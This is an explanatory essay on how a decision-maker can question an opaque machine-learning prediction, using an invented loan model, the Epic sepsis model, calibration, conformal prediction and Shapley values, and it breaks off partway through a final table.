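# How to question an opaque machine-learning prediction before acting on it

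## Opaque predictions and the questions one puts to a human adviser

A predictive model is a rule, usually a computer program, that uses facts about a case to estimate something not yet known about it, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, or whether a defendant will turn up for trial. In machine learning, a training program produces the rule, rather than a person writing it by hand. The program compares the model's estimates with the known outcomes of a large number of past cases and adjusts the numbers inside the model until the estimates match the outcomes as closely as it can make them. The model then runs on new cases. Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), lists credit, employment, pretrial detention, sentencing, child welfare and tax auditing among the decisions for which institutions use such tools or have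 considered them.

People who receive these predictions often cannot follow how the model made them, but have to act anyway. Patients, jurors and clients have always been in roughly the same position with doctors, expert witnesses and lawyers. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what a layperson can sensibly ask about an expert, and most of these questions also apply to models, with changes.

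### From features to a decision

Each item of input to a model is a feature. A small invented case, a bank that lends to private customers, has only three, and each is either 0 or 1. M is 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, D is 1 if the applicant has high debt, and J is 1 if the applicant has held the current job for under a year. The model's estimate of the risk of default, in percent, is

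risk = 5 + 10M + 5D + 15MD + 5J

Training would have set the five numbers in this formula. The term 15MD is an interaction: it counts only when M and D are both 1. A missed payment therefore adds 10 points for an applicant with low debt and 25 points for one with high debt. With three yes-or-no features there are eight possible applicants:

| Missed payment (M) | High debt (D) | Job under a year (J) | Risk | Decision |
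|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | lend |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% | lend |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% | lend |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 15% | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15% | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% | lend |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 35% | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | refuse |

The last column comes from a threshold, a cut-off that turns a prediction into a decision. This bank refuses a loan when the predicted risk of default is 25% or more, a figure chosen by someone at the bank, not by the model. If the bank earns g on a loan that the customer repays and loses l on one that defaults, then lending at risk p pays on average when (1 − p)g is larger than pl, or equivalently when p is below g/(g + l). A threshold of 25% therefore suits a lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. A lender with different costs could use the same model with a threshold of 45% and accept everyone in the table.

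The applicant in this case has all three features, so the model's output is 5 + 10 + 5 + 15 + 5 = 40%, and the bank refuses. Even if the 40% is exactly right, 60 out of every 100 such applicants would have repaid. The loan officer sees only the three inputs and the 40%. The reader also sees the formula and can check the results of any method of questioning against it, which no user of a real opaque model can do.

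### Why the user cannot follow the model

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose user sees the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. In a 2016 article on how machine-learning systems "think", Jenna Burrell separated three reasons for this. The first is secrecy, as when a firm guards its model as a trade secret or an agency hides it so that people cannot game it. The second is lack of expertise, since most doctors and loan officers have never needed to read code. The third is complexity, which prevents even specialists from following the model. A model that weighs thousands of features at once does not proceed in steps small enough for a person to hold in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes internal states of millions of interdependent values, and large language models have far more. The legal scholars Andrew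 Selbst and Solon Barocas reserve the word "inscrutability" for this condition, in which the rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection".

The remedy depends on which of these kinds of opacity one faces. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a hired specialist can make up for missing expertise. Neither helps much with complexity, since a bank could publish the billion numbers in its model and its loan officers would understand the predictions no better. In the invented case, the officer's only obstacle is secrecy, because anyone who can add could follow the formula. The case therefore illustrates complexity poorly, but it is convenient for checking methods that are meant to cope with it.

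Those methods mostly produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a prediction that a separate method produces afterwards, without reading the model itself. Mittelstadt and his co-authors distinguish these accounts of how a model behaved from transparency, which concerns how it works inside. A post-hoc explanation may be a sentence, a picture that highlights part of a scan, a set of similar past cases, or a much simpler model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the one in question. They compare the simpler models to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Someone who receives such an approximation without knowing where it fails may be worse off than someone who receives no explanation.

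In the loan case, for example, suppose an analyst studies only the bank's low-debt customers and reports that the risk is 5 + 10M + 5J. The formula is exactly right for those customers. For this applicant, who has high debt, it gives 20%, well below the threshold, but the model's actual output is 40%. The officer cannot tell from the simpler formula alone that it does not apply to this applicant.

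### The person who decides and the person decided about

The decision-maker and the decision subject want different things from the 40% prediction. The decision-maker, here the loan officer, must decide whether to rely on it, usually before the outcome is known. The decision subject, here the applicant, learns of the refusal afterwards and may want to understand it, to do better next time, or to show that it was wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues give typical questions a decision subject might ask, such as "Am I being treated fairly?", and contrast them with those of developers, who ask whether the system is working as intended.

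An answer that helps either the applicant or the officer can be useless to the other. The applicant can use the fact that a longer time in the job lowers the score, whether or not the model is any good, but that fact doesn't tell the officer whether 40% is a sound estimate. The officer can ask the bank for figures on thousands of earlier loans, while the applicant knows things about their own life that aren't in any file.

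According to Strandburg, the debate about explanation has focused mainly on the people being decided about, and has neglected how much the people on the deciding side need to explain things to one another. In large organisations, different people often set the goals, turn them into criteria and apply the criteria to cases. An inscrutable tool can disrupt explanation among all of them. The loan officer applies criteria that others set. Those people decided what the model should predict and where the threshold lies, and the officer may never have met them.

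### How a layperson can judge an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form, in which two supposed experts contradict each other and a novice must decide whom to believe, without any opinions of his own in the field that he would rely on. Goldman disagreed with John Hardwig's conclusion that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that the expert has good ones. In one of his examples, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears somebody describe the make and colour of the passing cars. The driver is entitled to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. He then no longer has any grounds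 for the belief, even though he has learned nothing new about the cars.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have, beginning with the experts' arguments. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which the novice cannot check, so the argument can seldom justify the conclusion to the novice directly. It may do so indirectly, because if one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the novice can reasonably infer that the first knows more. Speed and polish are weaker signs, since a coached witness has both. The same caution applies to language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

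Agreement among other experts looks like stronger evidence than it often is. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe some claim H. What their agreement is worth depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false, and that ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

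If each expert accepts a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, the first factor is 4, which moves a novice from even odds to 80% confidence. If Y judges independently, the second factor is also 4, and the product of 16 raises confidence to about 94%. If Y is instead a disciple who repeats whatever X believes, the second factor is 1, and the novice should stay at 80%, however many disciples there are. As Goldman points out, Y need not be a perfect copy. A follower who echoes X only 40% of the time also adds nothing, provided he does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong.

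He treats credentials as a special case of agreement, because a degree or licence records that other experts once found the holder competent. Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. He cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect, and it also undermines agreement as evidence.

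The last source of evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman considers perhaps the best of all. A novice who cannot judge an expert's current answers would seem unable to judge past ones either. Goldman answers that a statement only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some way of knowing them that the novice lacks, and the novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. Goldman acknowledges that this check is not always available. A juror, for example, cannot look up the records of rival witnesses.

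### The same evidence about a model

Whether a model can be an expert is disputed. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) proposed basing the ethical use of opaque systems on how laypeople deal with experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the inference from high accuracy to expertise and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a more recent critic that the analogy never required AI to be an expert, only a possible source of authority and trust. The position that assumes the least is probably the one Bell (2026) defends in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, which is that when deciding whether to rely on the system, we can treat it as if it were a person giving testimony, while denying that it is one. That is enough for a loan officer, and whether people and machines should have to meet the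 same standard is a separate question.

The analogy is imperfect. Goldman's novice can watch two experts argue, but the officer has only one model and so has to supply the objections. On the other hand, the officer knows about lending, just as a doctor who reads a model's output knows medicine and a caseworker knows families. They are laypeople about the model, but they can judge much of its subject matter for themselves, which Goldman's novice by definition cannot do.

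Credentials are much less useful for judging an opaque model than for judging a human adviser. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that patients trust a clinician because of training and experience, whereas the owner of a washing machine that predicts its own running time learns how far to trust the display by comparing it with the clock. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that human experts' credentials are backed by peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty. They want new credentialing systems for AI, and agreed thresholds of tested competence that systems must meet before wide deployment. Until those exist, a model's certificate provides little assurance beyond the tests it is based on.

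The model's track record therefore matters more, and so do the people who measured it. *Of Opaque Oracles* (2025) argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, without trusting it, provided there is compelling empirical proof of its reliability and the researchers who tested it can be trusted to have done so properly. This makes the testers' interests relevant. A model has nothing to gain from a refused loan, but the firm that sold it may have run the only tests, and the cancer-drug figures are a good reason to be wary of that.

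Asking for arguments changes the most when the adviser is a model. An ordinary model gives none, and the officer could not use a full print-out of its arithmetic as one. The Cambridge doctoral thesis *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* makes the same point about people: a physician who explained every step behind a cancer regime, including doses and timings, would probably not leave the patient better able to judge whether it was right. A user can instead ask narrower questions, each of which replaces part of what an expert's argument would have supplied. Together with the questions about the record and outside evidence, there are six.

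| Question about the prediction | What it replaces in a human expert | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the model right, and how certain is this prediction? | Track record and credentials | How many past applicants with a score of 40% defaulted? |
| Which inputs drove it? | The argument's premises | How much of the 40% is due to the missed payment, the debt and the new job? |
| What would have changed it? | Answers to objections | Which different inputs would have given less than 25%? |
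| Are the model's reasons causes in the world? | The soundness of the argument | Would paying off the debt make default less likely, or only lower the score? |
| If it came from a language model, what account does the model give of its answer? | The argument in the expert's own words | None, since a formula gives no account of itself |
| What does independent evidence show? | Agreement of other experts | Does information that the model never used point the same way? |

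The table has no row for interests because they are relevant to every row. Somebody chose the test, the explanation method and the second source, and their interests may have influenced those choices.

The question about the model's record comes first because a bad record ends the inquiry. If applicants with a score of 40% had defaulted no more often than applicants with a score of 10%, the officer would have no reason to ask which inputs produced the 40%. The record is also harder to judge than in the eclipse case. Goldman's experts are impressive because they pick the one right answer out of a great many, which people rarely do by luck. The loan model gives only a percentage, and 40% is compatible with either default or repayment, so it takes a large number of cases to show whether the officer should believe the figure.

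## Finding out how often the model is right and how sure it is in this case

A model's record shows how well it predicts one outcome, called its target, so the first thing to find out is whether the decision depends on that outcome. Engineers often pick a target because a database already holds it for thousands of past cases. A model can predict such a target accurately and still mislead the person who acts on the prediction.

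### A health programme that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to help choose patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs and scores of one widely used product, along with later patient outcomes, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

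The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the hospital was looking for sick people, and at the 97th percentile of scores Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients received less care, so their care cost $1,801 less a year. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill they were, even though the software did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if Black and White patients with the same score were equally healthy, the share of Black patients among those put forward automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

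The researchers then trained their own models on the same data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The doctors who reviewed the original scores had corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random choice among patients with similar scores.

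The researchers found this problem by taking patients with equal scores and comparing them on a second measure that was closer to the programme's purpose. Checking the scores against later costs would not have exposed it. A decision-maker with outcome data can make the same kind of comparison, after asking the supplier exactly how it defined the target.

The loan model predicts default, which is close to, but not the same as, what the bank cares about. The model treats all defaults alike, and the bank sets its threshold using a single figure for the loss from a default. But a borrower who stops paying in the last month costs the bank far less than one who stops in the first.

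### A record check on one's own cases

A supplier's accuracy figures come from its own test cases and its own definition of a correct answer. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that high accuracy on past data does not establish that a diagnostic system is useful. That also depends on the population, on how common the disease is, on the threshold and calibration, and on what each kind of error costs. A local check can cover most of this without any access to the inside of the model:

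1. Take all the cases from a recent period at the place where the model will run, except any that the developer used for training.
2. For each case, note the score the model gave, or would have given with the information available at the time. Then note the outcome, using a definition fixed in advance.
3. At the threshold in use, count the people the model flagged wrongly and the people it missed.
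4. Sort the cases into bands by score, and compare the scores in each band with the share of people who had the outcome.
5. Repeat the counts for subgroups, such as age groups, or the branches of a bank.

People often confuse the two percentages that summarise a model's errors. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. Published tests usually also give the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC does not depend on any threshold. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

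### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

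In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, gives the model's sensitivity in that test as 33% and its positive predictive value as 12%. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so in 1,000 such stays about 70 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 23 of them, missed 47, and raised about 170 false alarms.

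MedCity News (2021) wrongly reported the AUC of 0.63 as the model "classifying patients correctly 63% of the time". The share of correct classifications would be a poor measure anyway, because a tool that never raised an alarm would have classified 93% of these stays correctly.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending doctors and nurses. But a higher threshold also misses more cases, and it doesn't change the AUC of 0.63. Part of the disagreement is about how to define sepsis, the model's target. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers did not dispute Epic's own analysis, but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when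 they suspect an infection, so a model with that input can look accurate because it reflects their suspicions.

Tests elsewhere gave very different results for the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

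Those results are for the first version. Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different kind of model and lets each health system adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

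| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site, where the first had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. It still needs local checking, because a score of 14 in Michigan is equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. If the Michigan hospital used Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC but not the highest share of correct alerts, because sepsis is rare there and the many patients without it can trigger false alarms. Staff at the four systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began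 within the next 12 hours. By Epic's count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### The loan model's record

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the loan model is calibrated, about 40% of the people it scores at 40% default, and about 10% of those it scores at 10%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that calibration lets lenders with different costs apply their own thresholds to the same scores. But calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that gave every applicant the bank's average default rate would be perfectly calibrated and wouldn't help the bank choose between them.

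Suppose the bank finds 200 past borrowers whom the model scores at 35% or 40%, the only scores it gives near 40%. If the scores were right, about 70 to 80 of them would have defaulted, but only 44 (22%) did.

Chance affects a count like this. By the usual approximation, the standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 200), or about 2.9 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 28%. The whole interval is below 35%, so the model overstates the risk in this band, but the interval includes the bank's threshold of 25%. If the bank earns g on a good loan and loses 3g on a default, it makes an average of 0.78g − 0.22 × 3g = 0.12g per loan at a true risk of 22%, and loses 0.12g at 28%. The officer has good reason to distrust the figure of 40%, but can't tell from the record whether the bank should lend.

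More data would help, if the bank had it. The band would need about 730 borrowers for the interval around a 22% default rate to end at 25%. The shortage is worse for subgroups. If the 200 borrowers were split into two groups of 100, each with a 22% default rate, each group's interval would run from about 14% to 30%. A small lender may therefore be unable to show that its model is calibrated for each kind of customer, even if it is.

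The bank could recalibrate the model by treating a score near 40% as a risk of about 22%. Whether that is wise depends on who the 200 borrowers were.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

A bank that refuses everyone with a score of 25% or more should have no borrowers with scores near 40%, so it must have lent to these 200 before it adopted the threshold or because officers overrode the model. Either way, officers approved them, perhaps because of savings or a steady family income that the model never used. These borrowers may well have been safer than the applicants with the same score whom the bank turned away, and nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes the record contains.

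The gap can be large. If the bank lent to only half of the applicants in this band and 22% of those borrowers defaulted, the default rate among all the applicants could be anywhere from 11% to 61%, depending on whether none or all of the others would have defaulted. Neither extreme is likely, but the bank's records can't rule them out. The bank could fill the gap by lending to a small random sample of the people the model would refuse, but some of those loans would go bad. In medicine or criminal justice, the equivalent experiment may be unacceptable. A cheaper option is to compare loan officers. If applicants are assigned to officers more or less at random, the most lenient officer's borrowers come closest to a complete sample.

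Hospitals have a similar difficulty. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis in 2026 only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so they counted patients with untreated sepsis as not having it. Alerts can also affect this record, because a doctor who orders a culture and antibiotics in response to an alert helps create the evidence that the alert was right. The researchers acknowledged that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, though the rate of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably after the second version arrived.

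### From the record to the person at the desk

The model's record describes groups of applicants, so an officer who wants to know how certain a prediction is for one applicant may look to the probability the model attaches to it. In many models, that number does not measure how often such predictions are right. Neural networks that sort cases into classes usually end with a step called softmax, which rescales the network's raw outputs to numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Hullman and colleagues stress that nothing in this step makes the numbers match how often the network is right. The officer should therefore compare a stated probability with the model's record for similar scores. Another equally accurate model might also give the same applicant a different number.

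The record applies less well the more a case differs from the cases behind it. When cases in general have come to differ because customers or conditions have changed, statisticians call this distribution shift. An opaque model usually returns a score without any warning, so the user has to look for signs of a mismatch. Some are visible in the inputs, such as a value outside the range of the training data, a rare combination of values, or a field that someone filled in by default. An applicant who has just moved from abroad may have M = 0 because they had no payments to miss. Other signs are visible only to someone who knows the area. If a large local employer closed last spring, many people with J = 1 are workers who quickly found a new job rather than job-hoppers, and the five points that J adds may no longer be right for them.

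A system can also be set up to abstain in doubtful cases and leave them to a person. Epic, for example, recommends disregarding scores from the second version of its sepsis model in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because it found them unreliable. This rule is sensible, but at the four health systems it left between 9.8% and 30.1% of encounters with sepsis without a usable score before the sepsis began.

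A bank that wants people to review its closest calls should measure how far each prediction is from its 25% threshold, rather than use a general measure of doubt such as entropy. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a rule that defers to a clinician whenever the entropy of the prediction exceeds a limit. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. It is 0.97 for the applicant at 40% and 0.72 for one at 20%, so the rule would send the first applicant to an officer before the second. But the second is closer to the bank's threshold, so a small error is more likely to change that decision.

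### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and the user chooses in advance how often the set should contain the true one. The method needs only inputs, outputs and known outcomes, so it works with an opaque model. With a target of 90%, the most common version goes like this in the loan case:

1. The bank sets aside 99 past loans with known outcomes that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
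2. It gives each loan a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. A borrower with a predicted risk of 10% scores 0.10 after repaying and 0.90 after defaulting. High scores mark outcomes that the model rated as unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90, rounding up when the result isn't a whole number. Here the 90th smallest score is 0.65.
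4. For the new applicant, it works out the score that each possible outcome would have. Default would score 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, and repayment 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.
5. It keeps every outcome with a score of 0.65 or less.

Both outcomes stay in the set. At this level of confidence the model cannot decide between default and repayment.

The guarantee depends on the new case and the 99 calibration cases being exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 would have been equally likely. The new case's true score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is 90 in 100. Whenever it is, the true outcome is in the set. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

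The promised 90% is an average over all applicants, so it doesn't mean 90% certainty about this one. In the loan case, every set includes repayment, but a set includes default only if default's score is 0.65 or less, which means a predicted risk of at least 35%. The applicants the bank refuses are therefore exactly those who get both outcomes, and everyone else gets repayment alone. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so coverage for this applicant is 100%, but the set tells the officer nothing new about whether to lend. All the misses fall on borrowers with a predicted risk below 35% who go on to default, and for them coverage is zero.

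According to Hullman and colleagues, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual without assumptions about how the data are distributed, yet applied papers sometimes describe conformal sets as "personalized". Average coverage also varies with the choice of calibration cases. With 99 cases and no tied scores, the long-run coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points around 90%. The selective-labels problem also applies here, because the 99 calibration cases are people who received loans, and an applicant whom the bank would normally refuse is not exchangeable with them.

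An undecided set is still useful if people read it correctly. In *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a paper on a form of lung cancer, a set containing both answers means that the measurements have not resolved the question, so the patient needs closer monitoring or more tests rather than a change of treatment. In *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, such a set is also a reason to retest. The loan officer could similarly ask for bank statements. Counting several coughs from one patient as separate calibration cases can break the guarantee, according to the tuberculosis paper.

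For the final yes or no, a calibrated probability is more helpful than a prediction set, because the set doesn't show which of its answers is more likely. Hullman and colleagues cite a result that prediction sets are the best aid for someone who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. A loan officer with that goal would refuse every applicant with a two-answer set, since the worst result of lending, a default, is worse than the worst result of refusing, a lost customer. If the officer instead trusted the 22% from the bank's record, they would see a slight case for lending.

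### When people are given prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people, and follow-up tests with another 150. The three tasks were to name everyday objects photographed from awkward angles, pick the emotion in a Reddit comment, and say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Some people had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets, which varied in size but contained the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists. People with conformal sets were the most accurate in all three tasks. In the emotion task they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three answers.

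The advantage was greatest when the set held a single answer, so much of it came from cases where the model was sure and the person was told so. On emotions, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people with the sets did worse than the model alone. The label on the screen was also misleading, because it gave "a 92% probability" that the answer was one of those listed, which presents the average guarantee as a fact about the single case.

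A trial from the same year was less favourable. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label photographs from a list of 1,000 possible labels. They imitated distribution shift by blurring many of the pictures or adding artificial snow and frost. On easy pictures altered in this way, people with conformal sets were right 79.5% of the time, against 89.6% for those who saw only the model's best guess and its confidence. On hard altered pictures, people with conformal sets did better. On hard unaltered pictures, people were right 52.8% of the time with large sets and 74.2% with small sets.

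Two differences between the studies could explain their results. The first is the length of the sets. Cresswell and colleagues used 10 or 20 possible answers, and their sets averaged fewer than three. With 1,000 possible answers, a set can contain dozens, and people overlook the right one even when it is there. The second is that only Zhang and colleagues' comparison showed the model's confidence next to its guesses. Short sets seem to help, and long ones are worth reading mainly when the model's first guess is likely to be wrong. Long sets may also contain answers that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets for cervical cell images reliably covered the true class but often included unlikely ones.

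Prediction sets can also help some groups more than others. In an experiment with another 600 people, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a common remedy, calibrating each group separately so that the sets contain the truth equally often for all. This made the differences in benefit larger, because reaching the same coverage for a group that is difficult for the model requires longer sets, which help less. When people guessed the occupation of someone in a photograph, these equalised sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% if the person pictured was young. For older people the odds fell by 9%, although a drop of that size could be chance. The researchers suggest aiming for sets of similar size instead. None of the three trials used professionals deciding real cases, so we don't know how a loan officer or a radiologist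 would fare.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites an experiment on skin cancer screening in which people relied on the model more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty expressed as a frequency. For the loan officer, "of 200 past borrowers with scores like this, 44 defaulted" is better than "40%". It also shows how many cases the figure is based on.

### The confidence that language models state

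A language model's answer can carry confidence figures too. The software may show a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) or a figure for the whole answer. A token's probability partly reflects wording. If a model divides its probability between "roughly" and "about", each word gets a low figure, although the choice doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. When the model writes that it is 90% sure, that figure is generated text like the rest of the answer, and Baydili and colleagues warn that fluent medical output can convey unjustified certainty. An office can check stated confidence as the bank did, by collecting questions of the kind it really asks, with known answers, sorting the model's replies by stated confidence, and counting how many in each band were right.

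Even a good confidence figure may have unwelcome effects on the reader. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for single tokens, for the relations an answer asserts, and for the whole answer. Marking single tokens made people agree with the model more often, apparently without making them better at spotting errors. Figures for the whole answer or for separate relations lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. People who saw figures for separate relations also clicked fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and said they relied on the AI more. They may have treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking the answer elsewhere.

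## Asking which inputs drove the prediction

The bank's record gave the loan officer a reason to doubt the 40% but didn't show where the figure came from. A feature attribution is meant to show this by giving each feature a number for its share in the prediction. It divides up the model's output whether or not that output is accurate, so if 40% is too high, the features' shares include the error.

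Free software produces attributions for almost any model in seconds. But the many methods for computing them give different numbers for the same prediction, even when the software works correctly.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one feature, leave the others alone and see how much the output changes. For the applicant with all three features, setting M (missed payment) to 0 lowers the predicted risk by 25 points, from 40% to 15%. Setting D (high debt) to 0 instead lowers it by 20 points, to 20%, and setting J (job under a year) to 0 lowers it by 5 points, to 35%.

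Each of these figures is right, and the officer could get all of them by running the model three more times. But they are not shares of a total, because they add up to 50, while the applicant's risk is only 35 points higher than that of an applicant with none of the three features. The 15-point interaction between M and D is counted twice, because removing either feature removes it. Adding each feature on its own to an applicant with none gives 10, 5 and 5, which leaves the interaction out.

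### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. Applied to a prediction, his method adds the features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in output, and averages each feature's credits over every possible order.

Three features can join in six orders. M joins before D in three of them and adds 10 points. In the other three it joins after D and adds 25, so its average is 17.5. D adds 5 points in half of the orders and 20 in the other half, which makes 12.5. J always adds 5. The three shares now add up to 35. In general, the share of feature i is

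φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features and S is a set of features that have joined before i. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S, and ! means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the values of a baseline, the reference case that the applicant is compared with. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the amount i adds to the output when it joins S. For M, the sets are the empty set, {D}, {J} and {D, J}. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and M adds 10, 25, 10 and 25 points to them, so the weighted sum is again 17.5.

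Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used Shapley values to explain model predictions in a method known as SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the shares and the baseline output add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. The answer is unique only after someone has chosen v, the function that assigns a value to each combination of features, and this requires choosing a baseline. The proof therefore doesn't show that SHAP gives the one correct answer, as people sometimes assume.

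Suppose the baseline is an applicant with only a missed payment, whose risk is 15%. The gap to explain is now 25 points. The missed payment gets 0 because both applicants have it. High debt gets 20, because adding it to a missed payment always adds the interaction between the two as well. The new job gets 5. In practice, SHAP software usually averages over a sample of past cases to get the baseline. If one applicant in five has a missed payment, two in five have high debt and three in ten have a new job, all independently, the average risk is 11.7% and the shares change again.

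| Question | M | D | J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the risk fall if this feature alone becomes 0? | 25 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
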